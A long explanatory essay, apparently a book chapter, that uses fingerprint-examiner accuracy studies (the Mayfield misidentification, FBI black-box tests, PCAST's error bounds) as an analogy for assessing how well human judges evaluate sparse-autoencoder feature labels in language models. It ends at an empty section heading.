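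Investigators also gave weight to the fact that Moses, who had no FBI colleagues, reached the same conclusion. His agreement is evidence against the explanation that Massey was reluctant to contradict a colleague, but it is much weaker evidence that the opinions were independent. Moses knew what the FBI had concluded, and later recalled that after finding eight shared minutiae, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". He was also comparing the same two prints, which a computer had paired because they were alike. That resemblance could have misled even an examiner who had never heard of Green's conclusion.

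The record made the agreement look more complete than it was. At least two other FBI examiners had looked at the comparison informally and noticed differences. One found it too difficult to finish in the time he had. The other was worried about the upper left part, which he did not think was a separate touch, and may have said so in passing. The laboratory did not mention any doubts when it reported the match.

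Disagreement was rare in any case. Wieners had run his unit since 2001 and had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. The lack of disputes could mean that examiners were careful because they knew someone would check their work, or that verifiers seldom caught mistakes.

When police in Madrid disagreed with the match, the laboratory repeated two days later that it was "absolutely confident", without first asking for their reasons. Green and Wieners had looked at the prints again, but nobody had an examiner who was new to the case check them. The Inspector General mainly blamed the laboratory's overconfidence in its own people. By then the examiners also knew that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. They had not known this when they made the match, but it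 probably made them less willing to reconsider. One examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more sceptical if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character in American advertisements.

The Spanish examiners also knew the FBI's conclusion but resisted it, so knowing the first answer does not force a second examiner to agree. They were right about the print, but their background knowledge also pointed towards the right answer. Their other suspects were Moroccans living locally, and they had been surprised from the start that an American's print had turned up.

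### Testing examiners on their own old cases

Researchers cannot separate the effect of what examiners know from the effect of what they see by studying a single case. They have to show examiners the same prints with a different story. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) did this in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, using the Mayfield case as the story.

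The researchers recruited five examiners, with an average of 17 years' experience, who had never seen Mayfield's fingerprint. All five agreed to be tested within the next year without being told when. For each, the researchers took from the archives a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match in 2000. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the cases, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then gave each examiner their old pair, said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and asked for an opinion based on the prints alone.

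Only one examiner called the pair a match again. Three now said the prints came from different fingers, and one said there was too little information to decide.

The experiment had no control group of examiners who saw their old pairs again without the story, and some would have changed their minds anyway. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached different conclusions about 10% of the time. If each of the five had a 10% chance of changing, there would be about a one in 2,000 chance that four or more did, so ordinary inconsistency is a poor explanation unless these pairs were unusually hard. The true rate of the effect is still very uncertain. Even if the five had been a random sample of examiners, which they were not, four out of five would be compatible with any rate from about 28% to over 99%.

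Dror and colleagues defended their sample of five examiners by imagining 45 more, none of whom changed their minds. About 10% of the total, they wrote, would still have proved vulnerable. The exact figure is four in 50, or 8%, which is no more than the inconsistency that Kassin and colleagues describe among examiners who were given no misleading story. The result is strong because four of the five real examiners changed their minds, and it would lose that strength if 45 others had not.

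Dror and Charlton followed this with an experiment that did include controls. Six examiners each received eight pairs from their own past casework, four they had called matches and four they had excluded. Half of each kind were difficult. Half the pairs came with no information about the case, and the rest came with routine case information that contradicted the earlier decision, for instance that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime.

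| Earlier decision | Story | Trials | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | None | 12 | 1 |
| Match | Suggested different fingers | 12 | 4 |
| Exclusion | None | 12 | 1 |
| Exclusion | Suggested a match | 12 | 0 |

Four of the six examiners changed at least one decision, and one of them changed three. Five of the six changes were on difficult pairs. Examiners changed 4 of 24 decisions on trials with a story and 2 of 24 on trials without one. This is weak evidence that the stories had an effect, because if they had made no difference and the six changes had fallen at random among the 48 trials, four or more would have landed on trials with a story about a third of the time.

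More importantly for the Mayfield case, no examiner in either experiment declared a false match because of a misleading story. The story in the first experiment only pushed examiners away from a match. In the second, the stories that suggested a match changed no decisions, and the one switch from exclusion to match happened without a story. Dror and colleagues had found earlier that an emotional story made people more likely to see a match in ambiguous prints, but the participants were university students, not examiners.

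Together, the two experiments show that what experienced examiners are told can change how they read a hard pair of prints. Eleven volunteers are too few to show how often this happens in casework. The experiments also do not show that knowing Green's conclusion caused Massey or Moses to agree with it.

### How much agreement is worth

The value of a second opinion depends on how likely the second examiner is to repeat the first one's mistake. Suppose four examiners compare the same 1,000 pairs of prints from different fingers, and each wrongly declares a match on ten of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all four are wrong about a given pair is 0.01^4, or one in 100 million, and a unanimous match is almost certainly right. If all four are wrong about the same ten pairs, the chance is one in 100. Each examiner's error rate is the same in both cases, but in the second the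 other three opinions add nothing to the first.

Mayfield's case was closer to the second situation. All four examiners looked at the same misleading pair of prints, and at least three of them knew that someone had already called it a match. The Spanish examiners rejected the match, and two people inside the FBI had doubts. Those dissenting views were more informative than another agreement from someone who had seen the same prints and knew the earlier conclusion.

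Several experts also agreed on a wrong match in the case of a Boston man named Cowans. *More than Zero* (2005), a law review article on fingerprint errors, reports that he served six and a half years for shooting a police officer before DNA evidence cleared him. The experts who had endorsed the match included experts for the defence.

In both cases, evidence from outside the comparison revealed the mistake. DNA revealed it in Cowans's case, and the fingerprints of a second man, Daoud, revealed it in Mayfield's. The Spanish police had Daoud's prints only because of an immigration violation. Wieners said his "heart sank" when he saw that the upper left part of Daoud's print fitted the area that had troubled him for two months.

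## What happened when examiners' accuracy was measured?

The Mayfield mistake led the FBI to measure how often examiners are wrong. According to the National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022), an FBI committee recommended in 2006 that the bureau run a black-box study of examiners. In such a study, researchers give examiners prints whose source the researchers know, and score the answers without asking how the examiners reached them. The FBI and Noblis, a nonprofit research organisation, ran the first large study of this kind in the second half of 2009.

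### The first large test

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 520 mated and 224 nonmated pairs. Twenty-one people had left the latent prints under controlled conditions. To find lookalikes for the nonmated pairs, the researchers searched an FBI database of 58 million people. For about half of these pairs, an experienced examiner chose as the exemplar either the most confusing of the computer's 20 candidates or a neighbouring finger of the person who had left the latent print.

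Examiners called 23% of the latent prints useless before seeing an exemplar. The main results cover the latent prints they considered good enough to identify someone.

| Answer | Mated pairs | Nonmated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 3,663 | 6 |
| Exclusion | 450 | 3,622 |
| Inconclusive | 1,856 | 455 |
| Total | 5,969 | 4,083 |

The false positive rate was 6 out of 4,083, or about 0.15%, which the paper reports as 0.1%. The false negative rate was 450 out of 5,969, or 7.5%. Five examiners made the six false positives, while 85% of examiners made at least one false negative. Examiners reached the correct conclusion more often on nonmated pairs (88.7%) than on mated ones (61.4%). Ulery and colleagues suggest that much of this gap arose because an exclusion usually takes less information than an identification, because examiners regard a false match as the worse mistake, and because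 the mated pairs included more poor-quality prints.

No two examiners made the same false positive. On one of the six pairs, one of the 30 examiners declared a match and 24 declared an exclusion. A second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would therefore probably have caught these mistakes.

Examiners shared false negatives more often than false positives. They wrongly excluded 5.3% of all the mated pairs they saw. If their mistakes were unrelated, two examiners would both exclude the same mated pair about 0.3% of the time (5.3% × 5.3%). The researchers estimated that this actually happened 0.85% of the time, about three times as often. The rate was higher because some pairs misled many examiners. In one case the exemplar was badly distorted, and 15 of 18 examiners excluded the finger that had made the print. The examiners worked separately, so experts can agree on a wrong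 answer without influencing each other.

About seven months later, Ulery and colleagues gave 72 of the examiners 25 pairs each that they had already judged, without telling them the pairs were repeats. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed answers became "inconclusive". The retest included four of the false positives, and the examiners who had made those errors did not repeat any of them, but examiners repeated 30% of their false negatives.

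Much of the disagreement was about whether a print held enough information for a decision. In the 2009 test, one examiner reached a definite conclusion on 7% of nonmated pairs and another on 96%, though they saw different sets of pairs. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute such variation to each examiner's unstated thresholds. The National Research Council had objected to letting examiners set their own thresholds.

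### The 2025 study

The FBI has since replaced its database with a larger one that finds closer lookalikes, which could make false matches more likely. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, tested 156 examiners on pairs from the new system. They assigned each examiner 20 mated pairs (prints from the same finger) and 80 nonmated pairs (prints from different fingers), and received 14,224 answers.

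| Answer | Mated pairs | Nonmated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Latent print of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The researchers found no evidence that the rate of false matches had risen. Again, no two examiners made the same false match, but different examiners reproduced 15% of the erroneous exclusions.

One participant made most of the erroneous identifications. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, count 11,394 answers on nonmated pairs, and 0.2% of that is about 23 false matches. As a rough illustration, suppose the one participant made 12 of them, the smallest possible majority, on 80 nonmated pairs. That person's false-match rate would be 15%, and everyone else's combined rate would be about 0.1%. The 0.2% average would not describe either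 that participant or the others, and a defendant would want to know which kind of examiner handled the case.

### How to count "inconclusive"

An examiner who answers "inconclusive" has not accused or cleared anyone, but has not solved the problem either. Researchers disagree about how to score this answer, and the choice can change the error rate enormously. Out of 1,000 nonmated pairs in the 2025 study, examiners would declare about 2 identifications, 698 exclusions and 129 inconclusives, and would reject the latent print in the rest. Leaving out the rejected prints, the false positive rate could be any of these:

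| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2 / (2 + 698) | 0.29% |
| Counted as correct | 2 / (2 + 698 + 129) | 0.24% |
| Counted as errors | (2 + 129) / (2 + 698 + 129) | 15.8% |

The last digits are approximate because the published 0.2% is rounded. The same calculations for mated pairs give false negative rates of 6.3%, 5.0% and 25.7%. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, found a similar spread in the 2009 data, where the false positive rate is 0.1% if inconclusives count as correct and 21% if they count as errors.

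Researchers who run these studies usually count inconclusives as correct, so an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would get a perfect score. Counting them all as errors penalizes examiners for correctly saying that some latent prints are too poor to decide. It also makes the result easy to misread, because 129 of the 131 "errors" behind the 15.8% figure are inconclusives.

Luby and Kadane propose dividing the inconclusives between the examiners and the prints. They imagine two tests in which a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. In one, two of the eight examiners say "inconclusive" every time and the others never do, so the answers reflect the examiners. In the other, all eight say it about the same one of four items, so the answers reflect that item. For real data they calculate

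examiners' share = variance between examiners / (variance between examiners + variance between items)

and treat only this share of the inconclusives as potential errors. In the 2009 test, examiners were unanimous on many pairs about whether a decision was possible, which suggests that the prints themselves explain a good deal. But every examiner gave at least 25% non-definite answers and some gave as many as 85%, so personal caution mattered too. Biedermann (2026), in *‘Inconclusives’*, a commentary on this proposal, describes an examiner's proportion of inconclusives as a measure of assertiveness.

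No single measure of examiners' accuracy is enough, because people want to know different things. A juror who has heard an examiner declare a match needs the error rate among definite answers, excluding inconclusives. A laboratory deciding whether its examiners are useful also needs to know how often they reach a definite answer.

### How many declared matches are wrong

Even with inconclusives left out, the false positive rate does not tell a juror how likely a declared match is to be wrong, because that also depends on the mix of pairs. Let m be the share of pairs that are mated, s the rate of correct identifications on mated pairs, and f the rate of false ones on nonmated pairs. Then

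share of declared matches that are wrong = (1 − m) f / ((1 − m) f + m s)

In the 2025 study, 20% of pairs came from the same finger (m). Examiners identified 62.6% of those pairs (s) and falsely identified 0.2% of the rest (f). At these rates, examiners given 100 pairs would make 20 × 0.626 = 12.52 correct identifications and 80 × 0.002 = 0.16 false ones. About 1.3% of declared matches (0.16 / 12.68) would therefore be wrong, or roughly one in 80, although the false positive rate is only one in 500.

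| Mated pairs in the mix | Declared matches that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 24% |

The bottom row resembles a computer search that returns many candidates but rarely the true source, as happened with Mayfield. Its figures depend on the examiner's rates staying the same whatever the mix, which nobody has shown.

In its history of the 2009 test, the National Institute of Justice confuses the error rates with the share of examiners' conclusions that were wrong. It explains the 0.1% false positive rate as one mistake in every 1,000 declared matches, and the 7.5% false negative rate as nearly 8 mistakes in every 100 exclusions. In the study's counts, 6 of 3,669 declared matches were wrong (about one in 600), as were 450 of 4,072 exclusions (about 11 in 100).

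### The presidential advisers' test

*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), reviewed several forensic methods for "foundational validity". A method has foundational validity if published studies show that its results are accurate and consistent, to a known degree, under conditions like those of real cases.

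For an objective method such as simple DNA analysis, researchers can check each step separately. PCAST argued that this is impossible when the crucial step happens in an examiner's head, so only black-box studies can establish the validity of a subjective method. It wanted several such studies by independent groups.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) would not accept examiners' existing proficiency tests as evidence of accuracy. The main company selling the tests graded answers against the test-takers' consensus rather than the true answers. The company's president told PCAST that the profession disliked hard tests and that testing companies feared losing customers over them.

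For fingerprints, PCAST found only two suitable studies, the 2009 FBI test and one by the Miami-Dade police. The Miami-Dade examiners made 42 false positives in 995 definite answers on nonmated pairs, or 4.2%. This rate is far above the FBI's, even though the Miami-Dade pairs should have been easier to exclude because the researchers had not searched a large database for lookalikes. The researchers thought 35 of the 42 were probably clerical errors, but couldn't be certain. Without those 35, the rate would be 0.7%.

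PCAST refused to remove slips in filling in answers from the error count, because researchers who discard errors after seeing the results can make almost any method look good. That is a sound rule for a validation study, but an error rate that depends so heavily on such slips is a poor guide to how well examiners compare prints.

### Upper bounds and the rule of three

PCAST wanted jurors to hear both the measured error rate and the highest rate that was plausible given the data, because the measured rate can be lower than the true one. If an examiner's true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. An examiner with a true error rate of 1% therefore has a 37% chance of making no errors in 100 comparisons.

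The usual convention is to rule out error rates that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The upper bound is then the value of p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no errors in 300 trials, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3/300, or 1%.

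PCAST describes an Australian experiment in which 37 fingerprint experts made no errors on 444 pairs of dissimilar prints. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate of 3/444, or one in 148. In a British exercise, 130 experienced examiners compared a latent print from a dimpled beer mug with a print from a different source, and none declared a match. Even if all 130 had reached a definite conclusion, the bound would be about one in 44. It would also apply only to that pair, since results from one pair reveal little about others.

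In the FBI's test, 164 of the 169 examiners made no false positives, but they saw an average of only about 33 nonmated pairs each. By the same rule, a perfect score on 33 pairs is compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%. None of the four false positives in the retest recurred, but with only four trials, the exact formula allows a recurrence rate of up to 53%.

None of the 224 nonmated pairs in the 2009 test led two examiners to the same false match, as happened in the Mayfield case. But if those pairs were a random sample of the hard comparisons that database searches produce, then by the rule of three, up to 1.3% (3/224) of such comparisons could still mislead several examiners. A laboratory that makes thousands of searches could occasionally encounter one, and a second examiner would not reliably catch the error.

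The same principle gives an upper bound when a test does find errors. PCAST excluded inconclusives from the FBI's results, which left 6 false positives in 3,628 definite answers, a measured rate of one in 604 with an upper bound of one in 306. For the Miami-Dade study, the measured rate was one in 24 and the upper bound was one in 18. All these bounds treat each answer as an independent trial. Ulery and colleagues warn that theirs is probably too narrow, because the same examiners and pairs recur in the data.

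PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison is foundationally valid but has a false positive rate that is "substantial" and probably higher than many jurors expect. Expectations were far below what the evidence supported. In a survey PCAST cites, mock jurors put the rate at one in 5.5 million, and a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified that it was one in 11 million.

### Volunteers and missing answers

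Most of the examiners in the 2009 test were volunteers. Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, object that examiners who volunteer may be better than those who do not, and that nobody knows how well the volunteers' average result represents the whole profession. In some forensic fields, courts have accepted experts with two days of formal training or less.

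Ulery and colleagues had conceded that their sample was not representative. They replied that no list of all American examiners exists from which to draw a random sample. Some of their results suggest that the bias may be modest. Certified examiners reached more conclusions than uncertified ones but were not significantly more accurate, and the 72 examiners who took the retest had a higher false negative rate in the original test (8.8%) than those who did not (6.4%). However, all of these examiners had agreed to take part, so the comparisons don't show how accurate examiners unwilling to take part would be.

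Other examiners sign up and then skip some or all of the questions. If weaker examiners do this more often, the published error rate will be too low. Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, tried to correct for this in a study of palm prints, where 37% of the answers needed for the false positive rate were missing. Their models raised a published error rate from 0.4% to at least 8.4%, and to over 28% when they also treated inconclusives as missing. The corrected figures depend on assumptions about the missing answers, and Khan and Carriquiry say that their models do not solve the problem. They want researchers to publish enough data for a better correction.

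A correction that large is less plausible for the 2025 fingerprint study. The researchers assigned 80 nonmated pairs to each of 156 examiners, or 12,480 in total, and received 11,394 answers, so about 1,090 were missing. If examiners had made false matches on 2% of the missing pairs, ten times the observed rate, the overall rate would rise from 0.2% to about 0.4%. To reach 8.4%, almost every missing answer would have to be a false match. This calculation does not cover people who registered but never answered a question.

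### Tests that examiners know to be tests

All the examiners in the FBI studies knew that researchers would check their answers. Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, cite evidence that examiners may declare fewer matches when they know this, which would make false positives rarer in tests than in real cases. In real cases, examiners can also learn a detective's theory or a colleague's opinion, as happened in the Mayfield case, but the tests removed such influences.

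The National Institute of Justice regards the measured rates as an upper limit for casework, because the researchers deliberately chose hard pairs and left out the Verification step. This is doubtful. Of the 71 participants who were asked and answered how difficult the comparisons were, 60 said they were about as hard as those in their own casework, and only five said they were harder. Verification should catch many errors if the second examiner doesn't know the first examiner's answer, but PCAST pointed out that nobody had measured how many. In the Miami-Dade study, second examiners looked at 15 of the false positives and endorsed none of them. That is encouraging, but by the exact formula it is compatible with their missing up to 18% of false positives.

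Laboratories can avoid the problem by slipping test prints into ordinary casework without telling the examiners. Ulery and colleagues considered this design ideal but thought it might be infeasible for agencies that handle physical evidence. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University, reports on a blind test that also covered the computer search. The true source appeared among the top ten candidates 41.7% of the time, below the 53.4% the researchers had expected from the quality of the prints. The FBI's black-box studies could not reveal such search failures, because the researchers chose which exemplar each examiner saw.

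Such failures can keep innocent people in prison. *Fingerprint evidence in exoneration cases* examines cases in which later fingerprint reports contradicted earlier ones. The most common error was missing an identification because nobody had given examiners a suitable candidate to compare. James Blackmon was convicted of murder in 1988 although examiners had excluded him as the source of a print from the scene. He was exonerated in 2019, after examiners matched the print to another man.

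### Accuracy without a defined method

Quigley-McBride and Blackall accept that examiners can be very accurate but deny that this makes fingerprint comparison foundationally valid. They argue that validity is a property of a method, and that ACE-V leaves too much to the examiner's judgment to count as a defined method. The examiners in a black-box study may all say that they follow ACE-V while using quite different criteria. The study then measures the average result of an unknown mixture of methods, and a court cannot tell whether a particular examiner uses a good one.

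Some researchers argue that eyewitness identification has more foundational validity than fingerprint comparison, even though it is much less accurate. Even when police follow the recommended procedures, about a third of real witnesses pick out someone known to be innocent. But researchers have spent decades comparing specific procedures, such as how to choose the other people in a line-up and what to tell the witness, so they can say which procedure to use and roughly how it will perform.

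This conclusion will seem perverse to anyone who mainly wants to know whether to believe the evidence. A defendant is safer with an accurate examiner who cannot explain the method than with a well-studied procedure that often picks the wrong person. Black-box studies are also designed to measure accuracy without investigating how examiners reach their decisions, and they can do this well.

Quigley-McBride and Blackall are right that an average error rate may not hold in a new case. They cite false positive rates ranging from below 1% to over 18% in different tests, and nobody knows how much of the difference comes from the prints and how much from the examiners' criteria. In the 2009 test, individual examiners' false negative rates ranged from zero to 34%. Because there is no defined method that a laboratory could check an examiner had followed, it has to test each examiner separately. By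 the rule of three, an examiner would have to judge about 300 nonmated pairs without a mistake for the laboratory to show that their false positive rate is below 1%.

They also object that a single partnership between the FBI and Noblis produced much of the evidence. PCAST had praised the FBI's work but had also asked for future studies by people with no stake in the result.

### What experience had not revealed

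Examiners were right to believe that they could match difficult prints with few false positives, but the claim that they never made errors was wrong. Experience alone could not have established either point. In a survey of those who took the 2009 test, 94% said they knew of no false match they had made since training, and 65% said the same of false exclusions. Yet 85% of the participants made a false exclusion within about 100 pairs. Years of experience did not correlate significantly with accuracy on mated pairs or with correct exclusions.

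The critics could not have predicted the result either, because the National Research Council's objections to ACE-V were compatible with a false positive rate of 0.1% or of 10%. Bite-mark comparison also depends on a trained eye, and American courts had accepted it too. But according to Khan and Carriquiry, PCAST reported in the same 2016 review that it was known to be invalid.

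## How well do human judgements of feature labels hold up?

Human tests of feature labels are much smaller than the FBI's tests of fingerprint examiners, and most do not measure accuracy. Researchers usually show people a label with some examples and ask whether the label fits, but rarely ask them to apply it to new text.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, reported a well-known early test. One author scored SAE features and single units of the model itself without knowing which kind each set of examples came from. The rubric gave up to 14 points, partly for how well an explanation fitted the examples. The median feature scored 12 and the median unit scored 0. Blinding made the comparison fair, because a generous rater would have favoured both kinds equally. But a high score showed only that the rater had found a convincing explanation, which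 might not hold for new text.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) had already described how a convincing explanation could be wrong. In BERT, an older language model from Google, the sentences that activated a unit most strongly often seemed to share one simple theme, but the strongest examples for the same unit could share a different theme when they came from another collection of text. The researchers attributed the illusion partly to common text collections containing only a small slice of possible English sentences.

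The invented "transport delays" feature could have misled a reader in the same way. If all the examples had come from travel news, even the weaker ones would have fitted the label, and the reader would not have seen the late parcel.

Showing only the strongest examples also hides the weaker ones, so many researchers now sample from the whole range of activation strengths. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divided each feature's activating examples into four bands by strength and took five from each. Such sampling helps only if the collection contains the revealing text.

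In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found cases where tokens that activated a feature were missing from its stored examples. They studied features of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, whose activating examples are public on the website Neuronpedia. They fed the model nearly all of the 256,000 or so tokens in its vocabulary, one at a time. For one feature, the 45 stored examples mostly showed the English word "the". The scan found 22 tokens that activated this feature, none of which were in the stored examples. They included the Italian "nella" and "nei", which mean "in the", and related forms in several other languages.

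Another feature did not activate on any token by itself. When the researchers put "Despite" in front of the tokens, 39 of them activated it, including "soundness" and "flawless".

Liu and colleagues' label for the first of these features was also incomplete. Their most specific version, Italian words such as "nel" and "nella", passed both of their tests perfectly. Sentences written to fit the label activated the feature, and near misses did not. But the label leaves out the English word "the", which filled the stored examples. The second test can catch activating texts that the label does not cover (false negatives), but only if they are among the near misses that a language model writes.

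Activating examples also don't show what a feature does to the model's output, so a label that correctly describes the input can be a poor guide to the output. Liu and colleagues amplified features and recorded which words became more likely. Amplifying a feature that responds to tourism, for instance, promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Among 215 features with well-supported descriptions of both input and output, 71% promoted words with a different meaning from the text that activated them. A language model classified the features and the researchers reviewed the results, so the exact share is uncertain.

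### Texts that fit the label but do not activate the feature

Someone who reads activating examples sees only texts on which the feature was active. This is like testing a fingerprint examiner only on mated pairs (two prints from the same finger), where a false match is impossible. The reader might name a feature "harmful requests" because every example is a harmful request, although the feature is inactive on half of all such requests. Anyone who used the feature to detect harmful requests would miss half of them.

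Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for these gaps. They gave a language model 15 activating examples of a feature, without any label, and asked it to write ten similar texts. They then measured

sensitivity = new texts that activate the feature / all new texts

Leaving out the label matters, because otherwise a failure could mean either that the feature has gaps or that somebody described it badly.

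Tian and colleagues examined 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, which would normally count as well labelled. Most did well, but 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. These were relatively easy features. The researchers had already dropped nearly 80% of an initial sample of 10,000 because the features were too rarely active or stopped responding when their examples were shortened.

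The scores might have been low only because the language model wrote poor imitations. To check this, annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. One of the paper's authors helped with the annotation.

| Source of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A real activating example | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" from the other examples |
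| Written to resemble the examples, but failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" |
| Written for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The annotators could spot an unrelated text, but they rarely noticed anything wrong with the imitations. With only 24 real examples for comparison, the true difference behind the observed rates of 83% and 79% could plausibly be 20 points or more. Even so, the annotators judged only one of the 62 imitations unrelated.

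The check shows that two texts can look alike to a careful reader when the feature is active on only one of them. The feature may respond to the concept only some of the time, or it may track something narrower that the readers missed. In both cases the obvious label is too broad. Anyone who predicted activation from likeness would have been wrong about at least the 79% of imitations that seemed "indistinguishable", but this is not an error rate for human judges, because the researchers deliberately chose imitations that had failed.

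Training can produce such gaps because it penalises active features. An SAE can reduce this penalty by leaving a general feature such as "mathematics" off when a more specific one, such as "algebra", is already on. A reader who sees only the general feature's examples will not notice that algebra is missing. Tian and colleagues also found that sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million.

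An SAE's size may not always be the cause of low sensitivity. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a type of SAE that keeps only the k highest-scoring features on each token and switches off the rest. They measured sensitivity by checking whether features stayed active when the same meaning was expressed in other words. As k rose from 32 to 128, the average sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.65 to 0.50, while the number of features in the SAE made little difference. Rare features often score only just high enough to be kept, so a small change of wording can let others displace them. Those closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those furthest from it 0.6%.

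Tian and colleagues had found the opposite trend, with sensitivity rising as more features were active at once, but they averaged over all the features they tested and mostly studied other types of SAE. Some of the losses in the paraphrase test may also be harmless, because a feature that tracks a particular word should stop activating when a paraphrase removes that word. Even then, the label "apologies" would be wrong for a feature that responds only to "sorry".

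### Plausibility, agreement and prediction

A test with human judges can measure whether they find a label plausible, whether they agree about it, or whether they can use it to predict activations on new text. Suppose ten people read the four strongest examples of the invented feature. All ten would probably find "transport delays" plausible, so they would agree perfectly, but they would also wrongly predict that the headline about trains out of Milan activates the feature. Of the three measures, only prediction would reveal the mistake, so only prediction gives anything like the false positive and false negative rates of a fingerprint study.

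Four studies from 2026 each asked expert judges a different question. Liu and colleagues asked them to rate how plausibly an explanation connected a feature's inputs to its outputs. Kim and colleagues asked whether labels matched the examples and, if not, what had gone wrong. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and Su), psychologists judged whether features controlled personality traits in a model's writing. *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison) tested whether medical experts could predict activations from labels.

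| Study | Features judged by people | Judges | Hidden from the judges | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 723 | Three psychologists | One another's first answers | 0.74 on average |
| Liu and colleagues | 40 | Two SAE researchers | Automated scores and each other's ratings | 0.84 |
| Bouchacourt and Brison | 30 | Five medical experts | Whether the feature was active | Researchers averaged the answers |
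| Kim and colleagues | 233 | Three interpretability researchers | One another's answers | 0.48 to 0.66 |

The last column uses kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For 37 of the 40 features, or 92.5%, the two researchers in Liu and colleagues' study agreed on whether the explanation was good enough. Given how often each said yes, they would have agreed on about 57% by chance, so κ is (0.925 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about 0.83. The 0.84 in the table comes from their full five-point ratings, with partial credit for near misses.

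This is strong agreement, but only about whether the explanations were plausible. Both researchers saw the same explanation and the same evidence, so both lacked whatever that evidence left out. They agreed less on a more specific question. When asked whether a feature's input and output had the same meaning, a related meaning or no clear connection, they gave the same answer for 70% of the features (κ = 0.58).

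Kim and colleagues' experts agreed less often. They had one to three years of interpretability experience, and each spent about two hours sorting features of a larger Gemma 2 model. The kappa values are rough because any two experts hand-sorted only 16 to 25 of the same features. The experts disagreed mainly about how strict to be. One would see a pattern that the label described well in examples where another saw no coherent pattern. Fingerprint examiners similarly differ over how much detail a print needs before they will reach a conclusion.

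Kim and colleagues assessed the experts by comparing their answers with a reference set. To build it, a language model and one of the authors sorted the same 233 features without seeing the experts' answers, and the author then made the final choice with access to the model's reasons. The experts' hand-sorted answers scored between 0.60 and 0.65 against this reference, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. These scores measure agreement with one more judge, and Kim and colleagues do not present the reference as the truth.

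The experts could not read all 16,384 features, so software learned from each expert's answers and sorted the rest. The results for all three experts classed roughly half the features as well explained and most of the others as incoherent. But the software's answers scored only 0.23 to 0.29 against the reference set, so these shares are weak evidence about how many labels are good.

### The nearest thing to an error rate

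Bouchacourt and Brison's test comes closest to a black-box study. Their SAE works on medical texts, in a system that finds documents to answer questions. They paired each of 30 features with one passage. Fifteen of the features were among the 20 most active on their passage, and the other 15 were inactive. Five medical experts read each feature's label, which a language model had written, and rated on a four-point scale whether the feature would be active on the passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of the 30 passages, and all three errors were false negatives.

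The result is encouraging, but 30 passages are too few to establish a low error rate. With no false positives in 15 trials, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 18%. With three false negatives in 15, the true false-negative rate could be as high as 44%. These upper bounds come from the same method used above for fingerprint examiners.

Even a modest false positive rate could make most of the experts' yeses wrong, because at most 64 of the SAE's 3,072 features are active on any passage. Suppose the experts detect 80% of active features, as they did in the test, and wrongly say yes to 5% of inactive ones. If they judged every feature on one passage, they would give about 51 correct yeses (64 × 0.8) and 150 wrong ones (3,008 × 0.05), so three quarters of their yeses would be wrong. A test with 15 inactive features might not reveal this problem, because judges with a 5% false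 positive rate would have a 46% chance of making no false positives (0.95^15).

The test also favoured good results. Bouchacourt and Brison drew the features at random from the 60 with the highest automated scores, which is like testing examiners on the clearest prints. Averaging five experts' answers also cancels some individual mistakes, whereas one person or one model usually decides on a label alone. And the experts applied existing labels rather than writing their own, so the test did not measure how often someone who reads activating examples names the wrong thing.

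### Searching for a feature that fits

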